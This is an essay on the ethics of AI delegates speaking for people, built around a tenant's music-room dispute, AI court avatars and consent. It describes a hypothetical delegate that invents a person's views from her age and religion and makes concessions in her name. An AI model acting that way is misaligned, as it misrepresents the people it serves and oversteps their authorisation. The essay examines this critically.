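The character condition protects evidence such as Nadia's years of piano teaching. She chose that work, it formed her tastes, and it bears directly on a music room. A delegate that could have learned about her teaching but argued from her age instead would fail the condition. Her religion is more complicated because, unlike her age, it is partly chosen. If she decided at 40 to become observant, leaving her religion out would ignore a major decision in her life. But the file contains only the label, not what she believes, how she practises or whether she sings in a choir, so the delegate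 filled in those details with other people's choices.

Eidelson thinks that respect sometimes requires attention to a person's group, because it can affect what their choices mean. Suppose Nadia missed every tenants' meeting last year because they all fell on a holy day. A delegate that ignored her religion might conclude that she didn't care about the building.

How much weight is "reasonable" is an open question. If a system treats observant people of Nadia's age as nearly unanimous, it will hardly change its estimate when she speaks for herself, as the weighted average showed. That is close to assuming that such people's own decisions make little difference to their views, so the system could take her remark into account and still fail the character condition.

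The agency condition is easier to meet. Beeghly illustrates it with someone who expects her to pick up a baby at a party. If this person thinks biology compels women to love babies, the prediction denies that she has a choice, but if they only think women often love babies, it allows that she may choose not to pick it up. Similarly, "Nadia probably prefers quiet" meets the condition, while "a woman of her faith could never accept this" does not.

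Both conditions have limits. Beeghly's man on the bus satisfies them, because he can't learn anything about the protesters' lives and he blames them for what he considers free choices. Munch and Knudsen, in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, object that locking someone up, for example, can violate her autonomy without affecting her individuality. Beeghly concludes that failure to treat people as individuals explains only some wrongful stereotyping, and that even then the objection depends on a deeper value such as respect.

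Step 1 of Nadia's argument should therefore be narrowed to the claim that when we judge people or speak for them, we owe it to them to give reasonable weight to the available evidence of how they have shaped their own lives. The argument then still succeeds against a delegate whose makers or users could easily have arranged for it to ask her. It no longer applies if nobody could have reached her and nothing else was known about her.

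### Demeaning treatment and wrongful beliefs

In *Equal Protection in the Key of Respect* (Hellman, 2014), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, an explanation that doesn't rely on the idea of treating people as individuals. An action demeans someone if it expresses that she is less worthy of concern or respect and if whoever performs it has the power to put her down. What an action expresses depends on its social context. Seating Black passengers at the back of a bus in segregated Alabama expressed that they were inferior, but seating teenagers at the back of a school bus expresses nothing bad about them.

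An act can demean someone without hurting her feelings or being intended to insult her. The city of Montgomery demeaned Rosa Parks when it required her to sit at the back of the bus, even though she refused and kept her self-respect. If Nadia laughs when she reads her delegate's speech, Hellman would say the speech could still have demeaned her.

By this standard, much stereotyping by a stand-in may not be demeaning. Prayer and early nights aren't shameful, and a respectful speech about them might express no contempt. It would be different if the delegate had argued that Nadia couldn't manage the room's booking system, since many people already assume that older women are incompetent. A neighbour who made the same remark in the lift would probably only be insulting her, but the delegate also has some power over her, because the committee counts its vote as hers.

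The philosopher Rima Basu argues that we can wrong people by what we believe about them, even if we never act on it. She also defends a version of moral encroachment, the idea that the moral stakes of a belief affect how much evidence it needs. Beeghly mentions her work as a possible explanation of why people, unlike cups, have a claim on how we form our judgements. On Basu's view, a tenant who believes that Nadia hates music because she is old and devout may have wronged her, even if he politely votes for the room.

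### Disrespect without a contemptuous machine

Whether a language model has beliefs is disputed, but if the delegate has none and feels no contempt for Nadia, then on Basu's account the delegate itself does not wrong her. Any wrong must lie in people's minds, most likely the audience's. Neighbours who accept the speech have some evidence for their belief, since they heard it from what appeared to be her representative. That is a reasonable excuse for a tenant who moved in last week, but a poor one for the man next door, who has heard her humming Schubert on the stairs for years and now decides that she can't stand music. He would also violate Eidelson's character condition.

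Hellman's account applies more easily to machines because an object can carry a demeaning message without having any attitudes itself. She describes the prison on Robben Island, where Nelson Mandela and other Black prisoners had to wear short trousers while prisoners of other races could wear long ones. Shorts were children's clothing, and the regime used them to express that Mandela ranked with children. We can likewise ask who speaks through an AI stand-in and how much power they have over the person it represents.

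The American Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited hotels from turning guests away because of their race but made an exception for people who rented out rooms in their own homes. Hellman argues that a homeowner who turns a traveller away for this reason expresses much the same contempt as a hotel would, but that the hotel has more power to put the traveller down. A landlord who gives every tenant a delegate that portrays older women as helpless resembles the hotel, while a tenant who sets up a similar delegate for his aunt resembles the homeowner, although he would have more power if she depended on him.

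On Eidelson's account, the designers are the first people to consider, because they decide whether a delegate asks or guesses when its file is nearly empty. They have never heard of Nadia, but people can make a rule that disrespects someone they have never met, as the staff at Dewey's did when they decided in advance which customers to turn away. Whoever sends the delegate may also be at fault if they know its file contains only Nadia's age and religion and let it speak anyway.

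Sometimes nobody has shown disrespect in Eidelson's sense. The designers may have told the delegate to ask first, the sender may have believed that it had asked, and the neighbours may all be new. If a software fault kept the question from reaching Nadia, the failure was an accident. But if someone discovers the fault and leaves it because fixing it would be expensive, they are choosing to let a guess about her group replace her view.

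### Harm to thoughts and feelings

A disrespectful portrayal can also affect how people think and feel. Researchers on algorithmic fairness distinguish allocative harms, such as losing a job or a loan, from representational harms, which come from how a system portrays people. In *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, Chien and Danks (2024) object that most definitions of representational harm cover only outward behaviour, such as discrimination or abuse. They extend the definition to changes in people's thoughts, feelings and beliefs that may lead to harm. In their example, an algorithm classifies a loan applicant as a credit risk but still approves the loan, and the applicant may think less of himself as a result.

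Nadia could be in a similar position after winning her music room. The harms that Chien and Danks list include stress, considering fewer options for oneself, and avoiding situations for fear of confirming a stereotype. After reading the speech, Nadia might stop mentioning her faith to neighbours or stay away from the next meeting. A flattering portrayal could have similar effects. Chien and Danks cite research on people seen as a "model minority", who can suffer from stress and low self-esteem and feel that others don't take their feelings seriously. A delegate that always presented Nadia as wise and gentle might leave her less free to lose her temper.

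First-person accounts make these effects plausible. Eidelson cites the writer Anthony Walton, who saw himself as a mild-mannered English major but found that strangers saw him as another Willie Horton, a Black prisoner whose crimes featured in the 1988 presidential campaign. Walton concluded that nothing he did would make them see him as an individual. He was describing strangers' reactions to his race. A portrayal by a person's own AI representative might hurt more because it is made in that person's name, or less because the person can blame the software.

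Chien and Danks don't measure how often such harms occur. Their case study examines a conversation about football in which ChatGPT named only men as star players, and identifies effects this might have on the user. They suggest using established psychological questionnaires but point out that many of these measure the level of something like self-esteem rather than a change in it, so researchers would need to ask before and after an interaction. Lasting effects might take years to appear, and by then it would be hard to trace them to one conversation. With a stand-in, researchers would need to question both the people represented and those who heard the portrayal.

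Someone can be wronged without feeling diminished, as Parks shows. The reverse is also possible. Chien and Danks discuss a model that starts to include women when asked what computer scientists look like. Some men might then find it less natural to picture themselves in the field, but they had no right to the advantage that the old pictures gave them. Similarly, a retired engineer in Nadia's building could feel slighted if his delegate didn't assume that he understood soundproofing, but he would have no good complaint.

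### An accurate stereotype, and a person who fits it

Suppose a survey shows that most observant women of Nadia's age do oppose late music. If nobody can reach Nadia, this helps the delegate justify assuming that she opposes it too, since a true generalisation may be the best guess available. But the survey does not excuse failing to ask her when she can be reached. Beeghly points out that one can fail to treat a woman as an individual by assuming she is empathetic, even if most women are.

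Munch and Knudsen would also ask why the generalisation holds. They accept the reasoning of a father who rushes into an emergency room with his sick son and grabs the first person in a white coat, because being a doctor explains both the coat and the readiness to help. They reject the reasoning of an admissions officer who throws away Muhammad's application because his name suggests a racial group with a higher crime rate, since belonging to that group doesn't explain how he will act. Inferring from Nadia's religious observance that she wants early nights falls between these cases. Someone who gets up at five to pray has a reason to want quiet, but the file doesn't show whether Nadia gets up then. Her age explains even less about what she would choose.

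Leah, the tenant who gets up early to pray, fits the stereotype, so the delegate's speech is accurate about her. On Eidelson's account, she can still complain if the delegate could have asked her, much as a student can complain about an examiner who awards the right mark without reading the paper. Her opposition comes from how she has chosen to live, but the delegate attributed it to her group. The complaint is minor, and Leah may be too pleased with the speech to make it.

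If the delegate had asked Leah first and then given the same speech word for word, the complaint would disappear. So nobody can tell from a transcript alone whether a stand-in has respected someone in Eidelson's sense. The two speeches are harder to tell apart on Hellman's account, because the neighbours hear the same words in the same setting. If the first speech demeaned Leah, the second probably would too, although it may matter whether the neighbours know that she approved it.

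### An equally large error with no link to a group

Suppose Nadia tells a clerk that her position is 8, and the clerk types 3. Her delegate then argues for a ban on the grounds that soundproofing is expensive. The error is as large as before but has nothing to do with her age or religion. Under Lippert-Rasmussen's definition, this is much like the stereotyped case, since in both the delegate failed to use information that was reasonably available. Most people would see a difference, because the clerk was careless but was at least trying to record what she thought.

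The comparison is harder if the delegate picks a number at random and happens to get 3. This ignores Nadia's choices as completely as the stereotype did, so both violate Eidelson's character condition equally. Munch and Knudsen similarly object that, on Eidelson's account, it is only incidental that the officer who rejected Muhammad judged him by a group. Anyone who thinks the stereotype wrongs Nadia more than the random number does needs a further reason.

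Hellman can supply a difference, because some assumptions about old or religious people express something about their worth, while a random number does not. Her account also implies that the difference depends on the group. If the delegate had reasoned that tenants on the third floor tend to oppose music rooms, it would have judged Nadia by a group, but hardly anyone looks down on third-floor tenants. She could object that it should have asked her, but to little else. Repetition also matters, because the clerk's slip affects one file, whereas Nadia could face the same assumption about her age at the bank, the clinic and the insurer.

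### Asking to be presented as a member of a community

Some people want others to see them as members of a group. *The Indignities of Color Blindness* argues that a state can demean people who identify by their race if it ignores race while considering other parts of their background. Nadia might similarly ask her delegate to introduce her as a member of her congregation. This fits easily within Eidelson's account, because how she identifies herself is one of her choices. A delegate that removed every mention of religion to avoid stereotyping her would give that choice no weight.

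Munch and Knudsen go further and argue that it can be wrong not to treat people as members of a group. In one example, Muhammad and Jenny apply together to a college that teaches students in teams, and the admissions officer scores their CVs separately without reading their joint letter. He considers them as individuals but misses what they proposed to do together. The same could happen to Nadia if her congregation had agreed to request the music room for its choir and she wanted her delegate to support that request. A delegate that mentioned only her piano would leave out something she was doing with other people.

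Their argument depends on distinguishing groups that act together, such as a choir or a union, from categories of people with no common plan, such as "observant women over 65". Confusing the two can be a form of prejudice, since people may see a conspiracy where there is only a category. AI delegates could encourage this mistake. If three observant tenants who have never discussed the music room each have a delegate that gives the speech about prayer, the neighbours may conclude that the religious tenants are organising against them.

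When someone asks a delegate to mention her community, she is also not giving it permission to guess what she thinks. In another of Munch and Knudsen's cases, a conservative union of African-American students states on its website that it opposes the university's new diversity policy. The dean reads this but tells the union's members when they meet that a group like theirs will surely appreciate the policy. He has recognised them as a group but ignored what the group said. Nadia's delegate would make the same mistake if she asked it to mention her congregation and it therefore argued for a ban.

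## Losing the chance to speak for oneself

Suppose a better delegate replaces the one that gave the speech about prayer. It has interviewed Nadia at length, and it tells the committee, as she would have, that she is at 8, that she used to teach the piano and has no space for one at home, and that she would accept closing at ten. It even gets her jokes right. Nothing in the speech is false or insulting, and the committee decides as it would have if she had come. Nadia may still object that she wanted to say it herself.

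Nadia objects to losing her voice, which could happen even if the stand-in represented her perfectly. When she speaks for herself, she decides how much of her story to tell and to whom. She might mention that she sold her piano after her husband died, or decide not to once she sees who is in the room. She can also answer the other side. If a tenant argues that a music room only benefits the young, she can reply before the others start to agree.

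She can also change her mind, perhaps after listening to the neighbour with the newborn baby. One delegate would keep defending her 8, while another would predict that she would give way and do so for her. That prediction may be right, but she has not listened to him or made the decision.

People do seem to care about this separately from accuracy, as the satisfaction ratings in the budget experiment by Anthis and colleagues suggested.

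### Experiments on voice and fairness

The experimental study of voice began in the 1970s with John Thibaut, a psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a law professor. They distinguished control over the decision from control over the process, meaning control over what evidence and arguments the decision-maker hears. Participants in their mock disputes were often content to let a third party decide, as long as they controlled how their side was presented. Thibaut and Walker argued that people want to present their case because they expect that to produce a fairer result.

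If that were the whole explanation, people would not value a chance to speak that could not affect the result. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this in 1990. They gave each student a task and a performance goal, but varied when the students could give their opinion of the goal.

| Condition | Could the student give an opinion? | Could it affect the goal? | Rated fairness of the procedure |
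|---|---|---|---|
| Voice before the decision | Yes | Yes | Highest |
| Voice after the decision | Yes | No | In between |
| No voice | No | No | Lowest |

The gap between the top two rows supports Thibaut and Walker, since students thought the procedure was fairer when their opinion could make a difference. The gap between the bottom two rows is harder for Thibaut and Walker to explain, because students who spoke too late to change anything still rated the procedure as fairer than those who never spoke. Students' sense of control over the goal accounted for only part of the benefit of voice. Lind and his colleagues concluded that people also value being heard for its own sake, perhaps because it shows that the person in charge considers their opinion worth hearing.

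These participants were students with a work goal rather than tenants in a dispute, and their ratings show only how fair the procedure felt to them. People may feel differently if they suspect they were consulted only for show, a possibility that later experiments examined. *When Will Grievants Desire Voice?* (2000) reported two laboratory studies in which the wish to speak depended partly on characteristics of the authority hearing the grievance. Nadia, for example, might badly want to address her neighbours herself but gladly let software deal with the landlord's billing office, where a delegate would deprive her of much less.

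### When an agent does the talking

People can feel that they have had a voice when someone else speaks for them, at least when they are present and know that the speaker is on their side. In one of the best-known experiments from Thibaut and Walker's group, participants played a business game in which one team was accused of spying, and the accusation went to a hearing. Participants were more satisfied with the procedure when each side had its own lawyer than when a single investigator presented the case for both, even when they lost.

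Nadia's delegate could work in three ways that roughly match the three conditions of the 1990 experiment. The first version asks for her views before the meeting and presents them there. The second speaks from its file, then sends her the minutes and invites her comments. The third, like her original delegate, gives her no chance to comment before or after the meeting. If the pattern carries over, she should find the first version fairest and the third least fair, even if all three make the same speech. Nobody appears to have run this experiment with AI delegates.

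Being heard also requires someone to listen. If every tenant sends a delegate and the delegates settle the matter among themselves, Nadia's opinion may affect the result without any neighbour listening to it. This is the opposite of the middle condition of the 1990 experiment, in which students had an audience but no influence.

### The ethics of speaking for others

Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem as it applies to human speakers. In *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, Alcoff (1991) asks whether it is ever valid to speak for people who are unlike oneself or less privileged. One of her examples is Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author who wrote first-person accounts of Native women's lives. At a book fair in 1988, Native writers asked Cameron to move over because her books were making it harder for them to be heard, an objection that would apply even if her accounts were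 accurate.

Alcoff proposes that people who want to speak for others examine why they want to, how their own position affects what listeners will make of their words, whom they answer to, and what their speaking is likely to do. She does not conclude that people should speak only for themselves, because that may leave others with no advocate and because no one's speech is purely about themselves. The question about likely effects is the most useful one to ask people who deploy a stand-in, because even with excellent motives and an accurate system, they may find that the tenants it speaks for have stopped coming to meetings.

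Salkin (2024), in *Speaking for Others*, calls this kind of effect displacement. She studies unelected spokespeople, from Martin Luther King Jr. to a neighbour who is free to attend a council meeting. Like Andrew Rehfeld, she holds that listeners make someone a representative by treating them as one, whether or not the people represented agreed. Listeners might treat the speaker's statements as the group's own, rely on the speaker to learn what the group wants, or invite the speaker to take the group's place when its interests are at stake. Salkin cites the journalist George Monbiot's complaint that world leaders saw the singer Bono as the representative of Africa's poor and so did not invite the poor to speak.

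Salkin is mainly concerned with outsiders who take the place of better-suited members of a group. An AI stand-in can displace the very person it represents. Once the committee has a speech from Nadia's AI stand-in, the chair may see no reason to contact her. The better the stand-in, the stronger this effect might be, because a poor one would give the committee a reason to check with her.

Salkin also says that representatives of oppressed or marginalised groups should consult the people they speak for, be open with them, welcome their criticism and tolerate their dissent. For a delegate that represents one person, tolerating dissent is too weak a requirement. If Nadia turns up and contradicts her delegate, the committee should replace the delegate's statement with hers, rather than treat the two as sources that disagree about her opinion.

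Speaking for a party does not always displace them. Salkin (2025) argues that even a judge can usually speak for a party without undermining impartiality or fairness. A judge might speak for a flustered tenant by saying, "I take you to be saying that the notice came too late." The tenant is present and can tell him if he has misunderstood. If a delegate makes the same remark in her absence, she cannot correct it.

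### Believed too little

Speaking is of limited use if listeners discount what they hear. *Testimonial Injustice* (Fricker, 2007) describes the injustice of receiving less credibility than one should because of the hearer's prejudice. Its opening example comes from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*. Marge Sherwood suspects Tom Ripley of murdering Dickie Greenleaf, and Dickie's father tells her that there is female intuition and then there are facts. He may mean it kindly, but he misses the truth about his son's death and wrongs Marge by undermining her as someone who can know things.

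Fricker accepts some uses of stereotypes in judging who is credible, because listeners have to assess speakers quickly and some generalisations are sound. The injustice can work through stereotypes that both parties recognise but neither believes, and a woman may keep quiet in front of a man who has done nothing to silence her.

A stereotyped stand-in can expose someone to this injustice in two ways. First, it can change how she comes across. Fricker notes that a speaker's accent can greatly affect how much people believe her, especially in a single encounter. Nadia is blunt and funny, but her delegate is solemn and devout, which in effect gives her a false accent. Listeners who are prejudiced against devout old women will discount everything she says, including what she says about soundproofing.

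The language model's own prejudices might affect how it portrays the person. In *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues compared how 193 people and five openly available models responded to 50 identity groups. The models rated historically marginalised groups more negatively than the people did, and privileged groups more positively. The study concerned AI substitutes for participants in social research, so it doesn't show that a delegate would make its owner sound less competent, but it is a reason to check whether one would.

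Second, the delegate can make it harder for people to believe Nadia later. Suppose she comes to the next meeting and says that she wants the music room. A neighbour who remembers the delegate's speech for a ban may wonder whether a relative talked her into it. If he doubts her only because he trusted the delegate, he is mistaken, but Fricker would not call this testimonial injustice, since prejudice did not cause it. It would be testimonial injustice if he would have taken a secular tenant of 27 at his word after the same contradiction. Neighbours will find it hard to tell whether their doubt comes from the speech or the stereotype, because both suggest that Nadia supports a ban.

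Someone can also be wronged before they speak, since prejudiced people may not ask members of some groups for information. A system does much the same when it infers Nadia's answer from her age and religion instead of asking her, though its designers may only have meant to save her time.

### Believed too readily

Fricker thinks that receiving too much credibility is generally an advantage and does not wrong the speaker in the way that receiving too little does. Davis (2016), in *Typecasts, Tokens, and Spokespersons*, disagrees. In one of Davis's examples, a man in a shop asks another customer where to find dryer sheets. When she tells him she doesn't work there, he replies that he knows, but she's a woman. He has credited her with knowledge she may not have because of a stereotype that many people would consider flattering.

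Davis mainly objects that this treats people as interchangeable, since the shopper would have asked any woman. In a more serious case, a professor asks the only Black student in a seminar, a woman, about her experience of an article about Black men. She is welcome to speak, but only as a voice of difference, and anyone who looked like her would have done as well. Davis calls this compulsory representation and says that it includes "the person of colour" in the discussion but not her as an individual. The practice also encourages the belief that everyone in her group has the same experience, and it can make her so anxious or angry that she says less than she knows.

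Declining the role of group spokesperson is difficult. The philosopher Leo Townsend points out that listeners may take someone in a subordinated group to be speaking for the whole group even when she has done her best to disclaim that authority. The philosopher Uma Narayan, whom Davis quotes, got so many questions about Tibetan Buddhism that she developed a stock answer: she knew as little about it as the people asking probably knew about Mexican Catholicism.

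An AI delegate makes such an answer less likely. After the speech about prayer, the chair might ask Nadia's delegate whether the religious tenants would mind if the room opened on holy days. Nadia would probably tell him to ask them. A delegate can answer from what it associates with observant people, and the neighbours have a reason to believe it because the answer seems to come from one of the people concerned. In Davis's examples, anyone who fits the description would do. That is literally true here, because a delegate that knows only a tenant's age and religion would give the same answer for any tenant who shared them.

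Davis's argument doesn't fit this case exactly. The seminar student is in the room and can refuse to play the part, whereas the neighbours give their excess credibility to software and Nadia gets none of it. That weakens Fricker's point that excess credibility usually benefits the speaker. Philosophers still disagree about whether being believed too readily is the same kind of wrong as being believed too little. Luzzi describes this debate, in which some critics of Fricker even propose cases where the hearer gives exactly the right amount of credibility.

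A single speech by the delegate can cause both problems. The neighbours believe the delegate too readily because it fits their stereotype of an observant woman of 67, and then believe Nadia too little because she doesn't.

### AI text in the first person

Few researchers have asked people what it is like when an AI speaks as them. Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues come closest in *Rewriting the Self* (2026), although they studied private reflection, not disputes. In summer 2024, they asked 28 people, nearly all graduate students, to write about something stressful. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rewrote each account in a more constructive light, still in the first person. The participants rated both versions, marked up the AI's text and discussed it in an interview.

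The rewriting made negative feelings less intense for 21 of the 28 people. But 22 felt less ownership of the new text, with an average fall of 1.93 points on a five-point scale. Nineteen thought it was less true to who they currently were, though 15 found it closer to the person they wanted to be.

One participant said the AI felt like it was "putting words in my mouth" and wanted control over how it described their feelings. Another accused it of twisting their words. A third asked, "Why are you trying to be me?" Several would have accepted the same suggestions from a voice that addressed them as "you". They objected to the AI presenting an outsider's advice as their own thought. One said the system knew nothing about them beyond what they had just written.

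Some participants complained about what the AI had left out. One woman wanted to keep the worry and setbacks in her story, but found that the rewrite had turned them into a happy ending. Others softened promises the AI had made for them. The participant who complained that the AI had put words in their mouth deleted a commitment to "embrace my unique identity and values" because it sounded more certain than they felt.

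These reactions can't be applied directly to a dispute. The tool was meant to change how people saw their situation, while a delegate is supposed to report it, and people can be expected to feel some loss of ownership when anyone else rewrites their text. Yang and colleagues did not compare the tool with a human editor or with a rewrite in the second person. On the other hand, only the participants and the researchers read these texts, and the participants could correct them. Nadia's neighbours would hear her delegate speak as "I" before she did, and might hold her to whatever it had promised.

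### People who gain a voice

The strongest reply to this is that many people can rarely speak for themselves anyway. A tenant who works nights misses every meeting. Another is so afraid of public speaking that she attends but says nothing. A third has a severe stammer, and his neighbours are too impatient to hear him out. Salkin makes a similar case for representatives in general. People can't be everywhere that others discuss their interests, and even if they were, they might not be invited to speak, might not know what to say, or might say it less convincingly than someone else would.

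Salkin also describes good reasons to let an outsider speak for a group. Its members may be barred from the forum, or speaking may overburden them or expose them to serious harm. They may ask for an outsider, or the audience may be more likely to believe one. That last reason could apply to Nadia. A delegate that made her argument about soundproofing without revealing her age or religion might get it a fairer hearing than she would. It would probably be at some disadvantage for being an AI, judging by the bargaining game of Godazgar and colleagues, and it would not change the neighbours' prejudice. A stereotyped delegate would bring up her age and religion itself and lose the advantage of leaving them out.

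Even the rewriting study partly supports this reply. One participant said that writing normally meant feeling something and working out how to phrase it at the same time, both demanding, and that reading the AI's version left only the feeling. The participant who complained that the AI put words in their mouth was also amazed by its choice of "often", which captured a grey area exactly, and felt heard.

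Zhang, Villa and El Ali (2026), in *Is it Me?*, describe a prototype that could help people who struggle with fluency. The user speaks, and an avatar in virtual reality repeats the words in a clone of the user's voice. It is meant to remove hesitations and adjust the tone without changing the meaning. The prototype currently takes about 11.6 seconds to respond, and the researchers have not yet tested it with users. In their planned experiment, the avatar will sometimes repeat what the user said, sometimes improve it and sometimes argue for the opposite conclusion, so a tool that helps someone speak could easily replace what she says. It will do each of these in both the user's cloned voice and a robotic one. The researchers warn that people already tend to mistake a language model's output for their own beliefs. A user who opposes a ban might hear her own voice argue well for it and come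 to think she had always supported it.

Whether a stand-in gives someone a voice therefore depends on how it is used. The content has to come from the person, as it did with Jerome Dewald's avatar. In facilitated communication, helpers supported the hands of disabled people as they typed, but according to later tests, the content did not come from the disabled people. The person also needs some way to stop or correct the stand-in before anyone acts on its words. For someone who can't speak, a reliable signal for "no" may be enough. And the audience has to keep listening to the person directly whenever they want to speak.

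The first of these conditions is hardest to meet for the people who have the most to gain from a delegate. Someone who is anxious, busy or unpractised will probably give it short answers, or none. This lowers w in the earlier weighted average, so the system bases more of the speech on their group. A tenant who never speaks then gets a delegate that sounds like people of her age and religion, while a talkative tenant who hardly needed a delegate gets one that sounds like him. A delegate can reduce this problem by asking a few easy questions about the dispute and leaving a gap where the person hasn't answered.

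Comparing the delegate with silence can also mislead, because the night worker might have had other options, such as a written statement, a meeting at a different hour or a friend who knows her well. If the committee offers a delegate in addition to these, she has another way to be heard. But if it stops moving its meetings because everyone now has a delegate, she may no longer be able to attend and speak for herself.

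## Consent and the authority to speak for someone

What a stand-in may say for someone depends partly on what that person has agreed to. A tenant who works nights might gladly send a delegate to the meetings she has to miss, but Nadia didn't send hers. Even a single click on "I agree" can combine at least five separate things.

| What a person may agree to | Nadia's version |
|---|---|
| Use of her data | The delegate may read her emails to the building's manager |
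| Being modelled | It may build a profile that predicts what she would say |
| Being spoken for on this matter | It may take part in the discussion of the music room |
| Particular statements | It may tell the neighbours that she taught the piano |
| Concessions | It may accept closing at ten in return for the room |

Agreeing to have your data processed doesn't imply agreeing to be modelled, and agreeing to be modelled doesn't imply agreeing to be spoken for. Nadia might let a company scan her emails for spam without expecting it to build a model of her. The technology makes it easy to build one without asking her. Andersson and Elmqvist mention a system called GUM, which builds a detailed model of a person from screen recordings and messages without asking them any questions. The step from being modelled to being spoken for is just as large. Jeremy Allaire of Circle used his AI twin for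 drafts before he decided to let his employees talk to it.

Statements and concessions are harder to distinguish. "Nadia would put up with closing at ten" is a statement about her, but once the neighbours hear it, they have little reason to offer her midnight.

### Whether agreement covers invented content

Suppose Nadia had agreed to let the delegate read her emails, build a profile of her and join the discussion, and it had then given the speech about prayer and early nights. Would she have authorised that speech?

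She arguably did consent to statements she had not foreseen. Anyone who sends a representative expects some improvisation, because nobody can script replies to objections they haven't heard yet. If her agreement covered only the sentences she had foreseen, the delegate would be useless. She could also have given it more information.

Nadia's agreement about data covers what she supplied, and she supplied nothing about early nights. The delegate took that from what other people have written about women like her. She agreed to a model of herself, not a model of observant women in their sixties. When she let it state her position, she presumably assumed it could find out what her position was. A friend who improvises for Nadia extends things she has told them, but the delegate had nothing of hers to extend. Her agreement to the use of her data, to the model and to having it state her position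 therefore doesn't cover the speech.

The answer changes if the sign-up page warned her, in plain words, that the delegate would guess from her age and religion wherever it lacked her own view. People can reasonably prefer a guess to having no representative. If she accepted the warning, she could hardly say later that nobody had permission to guess. But she can't accept it for her neighbours, who never agreed to treat a guess as her position, so they would need the same warning. Permission to guess her views also doesn't include permission to make concessions for her. She can correct a wrong guess about her views at the next meeting, but by then a guessed concession may already have lost her the room.

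### Who set up the stand-in

If Nadia sets up the delegate herself, she can give or withhold each kind of agreement, and the main risk is that she doesn't know what she has agreed to. Suppose instead that her landlord sets it up, under a lease that lets him assign a delegate to any tenant who doesn't answer a letter within a week. She signed the lease because she needed the flat, and he is on the other side of many of her disputes. Even a perfectly accurate delegate would let him find out what she would settle for before she decided to tell him.

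An employer falls in between. It already holds years of an employee's messages, and she may not feel free to refuse a twin built from them. Allaire trained his own twin, so his consent isn't in doubt. One of his employees would be in a much weaker position if the company built her twin and a manager asked it whether she would mind a transfer. Andersson and Elmqvist call the consent of the modelled person an equally pressing problem but leave it for separate research.

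Parties to a mediation have usually agreed to a procedure. Participants in the Habermas Machine study still ranked the statements themselves, so the system's predictions stayed roughly within what they had agreed to. A mediator that drops a proposal because it predicts Nadia will refuse goes beyond such an agreement, because it makes a choice she had kept for herself.

Relatives often act for a person who can't consent. A daughter with power of attorney can settle her mother's claim against a landlord even if she is bad at predicting what her mother would want, a familiar problem when relatives decide for patients who can't speak. But that authority doesn't obviously let her have an avatar tell the landlord, in her mother's voice, that her mother forgives him.

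Two American court cases show how far consent can settle whether an avatar may speak for someone. Jerome Dewald fully consented to his avatar, which presented his own arguments. Christopher Pelkey had died and could not consent to his, so his sister wrote its statement from what she knew of him. Neither is a proven case of stereotyping.

### Jerome Dewald's avatar

Dewald was appealing in a dispute with a former employer, and the New York court had allowed him to play a prerecorded video. Neumeister reports in *A man who used an AI avatar in court* (2025) that the video, played on March 26, 2025, showed a smiling, youthful man in a sweater who introduced himself as "a humble pro se", meaning someone who represents himself. Justice Sallie Manzanet-Daniels asked whether the man was counsel. Dewald replied that he had generated the man, who wasn't real. She told him he should have mentioned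 that in his application.

Dewald made the video himself, so he had given all five kinds of agreement. The judges had agreed to watch a video, but not to hear an invented person speak as Dewald. A represented person's consent settles what others may do in his name, but it doesn't oblige listeners to accept the arrangement, and they can't decide whether to accept it until someone tells them about it.

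According to The New York Times' *Man Employs A.I. Avatar in Legal Appeal, and Judge Isn't Amused* (2025), Dewald first tried to make a replica of himself but used an invented man because of technical difficulties. A replica would have looked more honest, but it might have misled the judges for longer, because the stranger's face prompted them to ask about it. Dewald then argued in person, stammering and reading from his phone, and later sent the judges a letter of apology. If he had mentioned the avatar when he applied, the court might have either allowed or refused it, since the judge's rebuke was not a general ruling on avatars.

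### Christopher Pelkey's statement

Nobody could ask Pelkey for his consent, because Gabriel Horcasitas had shot him dead in 2021. Arizona lets a victim's family address the judge before sentencing. His sister, Stacey Wales, wrote a script for an AI likeness of him and played the video for the judge on May 1, 2025. Her husband and his business partner made the video, and had made similar ones of dead company founders for corporate clients.

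Wales was more careful about the limits of her knowledge than Nadia's delegate was. Martinson's *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* (2025) reports that Wales knew her brother believed in forgiveness, so she had the likeness say so. She thought he would have forgiven Horcasitas but left this out because it was a personal choice he would have had to make. She also didn't request a particular sentence, because she didn't know how many years he would have wanted. In terms of the five objects, she was willing to state his beliefs but avoided making decisions for him.

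Her listeners largely missed the distinction. Judge Todd Lang spoke of Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" of Horcasitas. WBHM's *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him* reports that the family's own lawyer told NPR the video was a message of forgiveness. Bot Mutiny's *Arizona Appeals Court Vacates Sentence Because Judge Relied on AI Video* (2026) reports that Lang also remarked that he hadn't heard Pelkey ask for the maximum. Lang then imposed ten and a half years for manslaughter, the most the law allowed because prosecutors had alleged no aggravating circumstances. The defence had asked for seven. Lang made the overall punishment slightly less harsh by letting a separate sentence for endangerment run at the same time, which prosecutors had opposed.

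Pelkey's relatives thought the likeness had got him right. After the video, his brother told Wales that this was what Chris would have said. Jennifer Sellitti, New Jersey's chief public defender, told Martinson that knowing someone well isn't enough. People who have supported the death penalty all their lives sometimes change their minds after a relative's murder, so Pelkey's beliefs before the shooting don't settle what he would have thought of the man who shot him. Sellitti would have let Wales describe Pelkey's beliefs in her own voice, or let the likeness read something he had written. His brother did read the court a statement that Pelkey had written. Melanie Foote, of Kentucky's public defence agency, said that using a dead victim's face and words without his consent might victimise him again.

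Advocates for victims' families disagreed. Renée Williams, head of the National Center for Victims of Crime, told Martinson that the video was no more prejudicial than a written or spoken statement, and that such statements are more about helping victims heal than influencing the sentence. Healing is a good reason to let Wales speak, but it doesn't explain why an AI version of her brother had to deliver the words.

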